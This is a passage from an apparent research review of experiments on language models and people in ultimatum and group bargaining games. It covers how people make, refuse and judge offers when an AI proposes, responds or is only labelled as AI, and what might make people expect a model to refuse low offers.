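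An offer of everything is much easier to accept than an offer of 10%, so this doesn't prove that Opus would also have accepted a low offer in the fifth round. But it is a reason to doubt that four refusals show a real commitment when refusing lost Opus nothing. A self-interested proposer could keep offering 10% until the last round, when the responder would have to choose between accepting a dollar and insisting on half and getting nothing.

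There is even less evidence on whether arguments can persuade a responder to accept a low offer. Players could talk in the games run by Jiang and colleagues and by Sinha and colleagues, so a proposer could defend a low offer. But neither experiment compared the same offer with and without a justification, or measured the lowest offer a responder would accept before and after hearing one. Yadav and colleagues kept each player's reasoning private. Vinícius Ferraz and colleagues studied "dark" personality traits in models playing a one-round ultimatum game, but a single round can't show whether a responder would still reject a second or third low offer.

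These experiments therefore leave open whether a model that insists on half would accept 10% after hearing that the proposer had earned the money or needed it more. Schelling saw this danger in resting a commitment on an ambiguous principle, and a model trained to consider other people's reasons might be especially vulnerable to it. The experiments are all simulations or laboratory games, and none follows a model dividing real money on someone's behalf outside the laboratory.

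## How people treat an AI that proposes or refuses

A model that refuses low offers earns more only if the other side expects the refusal. A program trained against the model can learn to expect it by playing many games, but a person facing an unfamiliar AI has to guess. In most of the experiments below, people offer an AI slightly less than they offer another person. They still offer far more than they would if they cared only about money and thought the AI would accept anything. It is less clear whether they expect a refusal or just play as they always do.

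### When the AI makes the offer

In 2003, Alan Sanfey and colleagues reported that people refused unfair offers from a computer less often than those from a person. Sanfey's team thought a low offer from a computer was less insulting because a computer has no intentions, according to *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026). If people treated language models the same way, a model that offered a person an even split would be giving away money it could safely keep.

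Most later experiments don't find this tolerance. In a repeated ultimatum game (Borthakur et al., 2025), people refused low offers from an AI more often than low offers from a person, though they refused generous offers less often when they came from an AI.

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five games online for real money, including an ultimatum game with 10 units to divide. In each pair, ChatGPT could take over one player's decision, but that player still received the money. In the conditions that disclosed its use, the other player gave two answers, one in case a person decided and one in case ChatGPT did. The researchers had collected ChatGPT's decisions in advance, from a version released in January 2023.

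Human responders wanted at least 41.2% of the money when the proposer was a person and 41.7% when it was ChatGPT acting on a person's behalf. The difference is statistically detectable but too small to matter to a proposer.

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) tested a much newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, in live play with 78 students in Osaka. The players had up to three stages to divide 100 points. The first player proposed in stages 1 and 3, the second player proposed in stage 2, and both got nothing if the second player rejected the last offer. Each delay multiplied the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4.

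GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of exactly 40% in 253 of 260 games. When its points were worth nothing to anyone, people accepted 86.0% of its offers below half, almost the same as the 85.3% they accepted from other people. In all 18 refusals, the responder would have ended up with fewer points than by accepting, even if GPT-5.4 had agreed to the counteroffer that followed.

People accepted 97.6% of the AI's offers below half when its points could count towards another participant's pay. They seem more reluctant to refuse when doing so could reduce another person's pay, which is useful to a principal whose model makes uneven offers. The size of the effect is uncertain because each condition had only 26 participants.

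People may also object when a machine only advises the proposer. In *Impact of Algorithmic Decision Making on Human Behavior*, Erlei, Awounang Nekdem and colleagues (2020) asked responders for the least they would accept out of 1 dollar. They then told the responders that the proposer could consult an algorithm, and let them revise their answers. The average minimum rose from 41.4 to 43.8 cents. In another group that was also given an explanation of the algorithm, it rose from 38.9 to 41.1 cents. About a third of responders considered the algorithm unfair, and they accounted for much of the increase.

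*For What It's Worth* (2022), a later experiment with 480 people, let responders choose whether to bargain with a person, a person with an AI adviser or an autonomous AI. According to Fu and colleagues' summary, many preferred a person even when that choice cost them money.

A model that makes offers to people therefore can't count on them to accept less because it is a machine. The lowest share people will accept averages around 40%, so offering half still costs the model little.

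### When the AI can refuse

People's offers to an AI responder are more direct evidence of whether they expect it to refuse. In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, proposers offered 48.1% when a person would respond and 45.3% when ChatGPT would. Offers to ChatGPT also varied more between proposers.

A drop of 3 percentage points can matter more than it seems because offers came in whole units. A proposer who goes below half has to go down to 4 units out of 10, and anyone who insists on half will refuse that. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), estimated what would happen if both players made the decisions they had chosen for an AI opponent. Each role's expected earnings in the ultimatum game fell by about 10%. When ChatGPT's own choices were included, expected earnings rose in both roles, because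 ChatGPT offered more than people did and accepted lower offers.

People offered ChatGPT 45% on average, which suggests they didn't expect it to accept every offer. Suppose a purely selfish proposer is certain that ChatGPT would accept 45%. Offering 45% leaves the proposer with 55% of the money, while offering 10% leaves 90% if ChatGPT accepts. The proposer should offer 45% rather than 10% only if the chance of refusal at 10% is above 39% (1 − 55/90). But these proposers weren't necessarily selfish, and a real person received whatever ChatGPT accepted, so some of the 45% may have been generosity.

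Fu and colleagues removed that motive in the condition where the AI's points were worthless. People still offered GPT-5.4 an average of 38.2%, compared with 41.7% for a human opponent. They proposed an even split in 9 of 130 games against the AI and 27 of 130 against people.

For comparison, a purely selfish first player in this game would offer only 16%, by the following steps:

1. In stage 3, the first player can keep all 100 points, which are worth 36 after two delays (0.6 × 0.6 × 100).
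2. In stage 2, the second player therefore has to offer 60 points, since 0.6 × 60 = 36. The remaining 40 points are worth 16 to the second player after one delay (0.4 × 40).
3. In stage 1, the second player should accept anything above 16.

Almost nobody offered GPT-5.4 that little. Since no one could benefit from the extra points, fear of refusal is a natural explanation. Habit is another, because people who are used to sharing might offer a machine 38% without thinking much about how it would respond.

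People had reason to fear a refusal, since GPT-5.4 refused 20 of their 130 opening offers in this condition, all of them below half. Its counteroffers gave the person 58 points on average, close to the 60 that theory predicts, but the refusals themselves departed from the theory. Keeping 42 points in stage 2 would earn GPT-5.4 about 17 after the delay, less than it would have earned by accepting the first offer in any of the 20 cases. GPT-5.4 was a firmer responder here than GPT-4 was in the standard ultimatum game, perhaps partly because it could make a counteroffer.

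Only some experiments find that people treat an AI differently from a human. In *Ultimatum Bargaining* (2024), Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues found that people generally made no distinction between human and algorithmic opponents in the ultimatum game, but that they gave up more money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person.

### Less fear or less guilt

People might offer an AI less because they expect it to accept less, or because they feel less guilt about taking more from it. Anyone using an AI to bargain for them needs to know which, because a reputation for refusing low offers could correct that expectation but couldn't make people feel more guilt.

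There is some evidence that people feel less guilt toward an AI than toward a person. A 2016 paper by Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch is titled *People do not feel guilty about exploiting machines*. In Dvorak and colleagues' questionnaire, people rated their concern for equality at 3.26 out of 4 when dealing with a person and 2.99 when an AI decided for that person. The second rating is still high, and a person would receive the money in both cases.

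The condition with a human beneficiary in Osaka could have separated the two explanations. If people offered GPT-5.4 less because nobody would benefit, offers should have risen when somebody could. The average barely changed, from 38.2% to 38.3%. But the instructions told participants only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, so some may not have worked out that their offers could affect someone else.

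Work on other games also suggests that people are ready to exploit an AI that cooperates with them, which Jurgis Karpus and colleagues described in 2021 as "algorithm exploitation". If a model gives half because of its training, people may not return its generosity. However, *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, a 2025 paper by Karpus and colleagues, found that people do not exploit cooperative AI in every culture.

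In social dilemmas of this kind, a player can exploit a cooperative partner by not cooperating, and the partner can't veto the result as a responder in the ultimatum game can. People's willingness to exploit a generous AI in these dilemmas therefore doesn't show that they would risk making a very low offer to one that can refuse.

### What people consider appropriate

Niszczota and Antoniou asked how people judge a model that divides money or refuses an offer on someone's behalf. In one experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated every whole-pound division of £10 in the dictator game, with either a person or a language model as dictator. In a second, 1,505 people in the US rated how appropriate it would be to refuse each offer in the ultimatum game. Either both players were human or a model stood in for one of them.

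Ratings ran from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, so they had a reason to report what they thought others believed. The table shows all seven predictions and the results.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The most appropriate gift is larger when the dictator is a model | Not supported: it was half for both |
| People rate a model's gifts as less appropriate than a person's | Supported: ratings were lower for gifts from 0 to 70% |
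| This drop is larger for gifts below half than above half | Supported |
| It is less appropriate for a model to refuse than for a person | Not supported: no detectable difference |
| This drop is larger for offers below half | Not supported |
| It is more appropriate to refuse an offer when a model makes it | Supported overall |
| This rise is larger for offers below half | Reversed: only offers above half showed a clear rise |

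The fourth result matters most for a model that holds out for a fair share. People did not think that a machine should take whatever it is given, although Niszczota and Antoniou had expected them to. They rated a model's refusals of the lowest offers about 0.1 lower than a person's, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

A proposer could think it appropriate for a model to refuse 10% and still expect it to accept. If the model does refuse, thinking the refusal appropriate might affect whether the proposer complains, retaliates or deals with the model again.

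People thought it more appropriate to refuse an offer of 60 or 90% of the money from a model than from a person, which is a disadvantage for models that make such offers. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that this is because the offer is unfair to the model's principal. In actual play, however, Borthakur and colleagues found that people were less likely to refuse a generous offer if it came from an AI. Their behaviour is probably the better guide, because it is easy to disapprove of a generous offer in a questionnaire.

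### People labelled as AI

When people bargain with a real AI, they may be reacting to the fact that it is an AI or to how it plays. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, isolated the first reaction by having people play every role. They told each player which opponents were "Human" and which were "AI", but the labels were arbitrary and no player knew their own. The results therefore measure the effect of the label, not how language models bargain.

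The 2,234 participants played in groups of three, with 12 points to divide in each of ten rounds. They moved around a grid in which each cell stood for one division of the points. A division became final once at least two players had stayed on its cell for ten seconds. A point was worth 25.5p at the start of a round and lost value steadily, reaching zero after two minutes. Groups kept the same members and labels throughout, and one randomly chosen round determined each person's bonus.

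The table shows results for groups that contained both labels. Opening offers are shares of the 12 points, made by proposers who faced one opponent of each kind.

| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | 87.9p | 72.5p |
| Rounds in which the player was part of the deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings in those rounds | 99.6p | 87.3p |
| Opening offer received from a player labelled human | 27.8% | 19.9% |
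| Opening offer received from a player labelled AI | 26.9% | 21.5% |

Players labeled as AIs earned about 18% less. The researchers attributed 71% of the gap to worse terms within deals and 29% to exclusion from deals. The gap appeared even when all three players agreed, and it was nearly twice as large in groups with two players labeled as humans as in groups with two labeled as AIs.

Godazgar and colleagues had also predicted that people would prefer human partners. When players labelled human faced one opponent of each kind and made a two-player deal, their partner was the other "human" 62.9% of the time. Players labelled AI showed no clear preference, so the results only partly supported the prediction. The researchers also expected players to keep more for themselves in deals with an "AI". Players kept 5.37 points with an AI partner and 5.26 with a human one, a difference too small to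 rule out chance.

Players labeled as AIs received small opening offers, but their final terms in two-player deals weren't clearly worse. These players were people who didn't know they had the label, and perhaps they rejected poor offers and held out for the usual share. The figures can't confirm this because they include only completed deals.

The researchers told half of the groups that the AIs were autonomous agents and the other half that the AIs were making decisions on behalf of other people. They expected the second description to reduce the penalty, but there is little evidence that it did. The gap was 16.0p with autonomous agents and 14.8p with delegates. A modest benefit remains possible, because the result narrowly failed a test for ruling one out.

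The experiment can't show whether people expected the "AIs" to accept less. No player had a veto, because any two players could make a deal without the third, so a proposer could offer an "AI" little without risking the whole sum.

### Letting a model decide

Dvorak and colleagues let people delegate their decisions to ChatGPT. People did so 38% of the time when the other player would know and 41% when the other player would not. These rates may overstate people's trust in the model, because those who delegated did not have to write a justification.

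The penalty disappeared when players couldn't tell whether they faced a person or ChatGPT. They behaved as if they faced a person, even though they expected others to delegate to ChatGPT. Someone who secretly used ChatGPT as a responder could therefore expect an offer of about 48%, although ChatGPT would have accepted less than people do. They would lose this advantage once somebody tested the model and learned what it accepts.

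People might also recognize a model by what it writes. The researchers showed pairs of human and ChatGPT decisions to 647 other people, who couldn't pick out ChatGPT's ultimatum decisions from the numbers alone. They did better than chance when they could also read the reasons for each decision, and ChatGPT's reasons were more technical than people's. In a written negotiation, it would be harder to hide the use of a model.

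Some participants could personalise ChatGPT by answering seven questions, such as whether they preferred "selfishness or altruism". Their opponents knew that the answers would shape ChatGPT's decisions, but personalisation didn't change how they treated ChatGPT. The opponents never saw the answers, so they couldn't tell whether they faced a tough or a soft version.

Delegating can also change what the principal asks for. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch reported in 2018 that people act more fairly when they program an agent in advance than when they deal with someone directly. Erlei and colleagues cite this result as evidence that people cooperate more through an agent. If it applies to prompts, some principals would instruct a model to share more than they would share themselves, and the resulting even split would come as much from the principal's instructions as from post-training. The effect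 may not extend to other kinds of behaviour. Godazgar and colleagues cite work by Nils Köbis and others in which delegating to AI could make people more dishonest.

### What would make people expect a refusal

General descriptions of an AI seem to have little effect on offers. Ozkes and colleagues used one algorithm that imitated human behaviour and another that maximised its own gains. People generally treated the two alike, even though they had reason to offer the second one less, since it should accept any positive amount. Whether an algorithm came with an explanation also made no difference. Godazgar and colleagues told participants that the AIs had learned from human play, which implies that the AIs would resist poor offers as people do, but proposers still offered them less than they offered people.

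Proposers may offer more when they see how often low offers fail. In a 2020 experiment by Erlei and colleagues, proposers made an offer to a human responder, then consulted an algorithm, trained on 100 earlier games, that estimated how likely a responder was to accept any given amount. When proposers could revise their offers, the average in each of the five groups rose by between 1 and 5 cents out of a dollar. The algorithm's best offer was half, however, so some proposers may simply have followed its advice.

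For a language model, the equivalent would be a record of how often it refuses each level of offer. The record would have to come from the same model with the same instructions, because a new system prompt or persona can change the lowest offer a model will accept. The proposer would need to see the record before making an offer and have a reason to believe it, such as confirmation from an outside tester or the chance to run trial games. A statement from the model about its minimum would not be enough, because it could be a bluff.

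Experience could replace a published record, but it doesn't always help. In Godazgar and colleagues' experiment, the gap between the labels showed no clear change over ten rounds with the same partners. They also cite two experiments with more encouraging results. In one, from 2026, language models overcame people's reluctance to cooperate with machines by acting fairly, but not by acting selfishly or altruistically. In the other, people learned to prefer trustworthy AI partners to human ones. Neither result concerns refusals, though the failure of altruistic models suggests that generosity alone doesn't earn better treatment.

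Disclosing how a model has responded to past offers would help the people it bargains for only if it tends to reject low ones. Proposers who saw ChatGPT's record in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment would have learned that they could offer it less than 45%, so the people it represented were better off not disclosing it. But if models that reject low offers commonly came with such records, proposers might start to assume that a model without one would accept a low offer.

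An experiment could test whether people respond to an AI's stated minimum or only to proof that it refuses low offers. Three groups would make offers to the same model. One would know only that it is an AI, another would read its stated minimum, and the third would see its verified record of refusals. If only the third group offered more, people would be responding to the proof rather than the claim. A version in which the model's earnings go to nobody would show how much of any increase came from fear of refusal.
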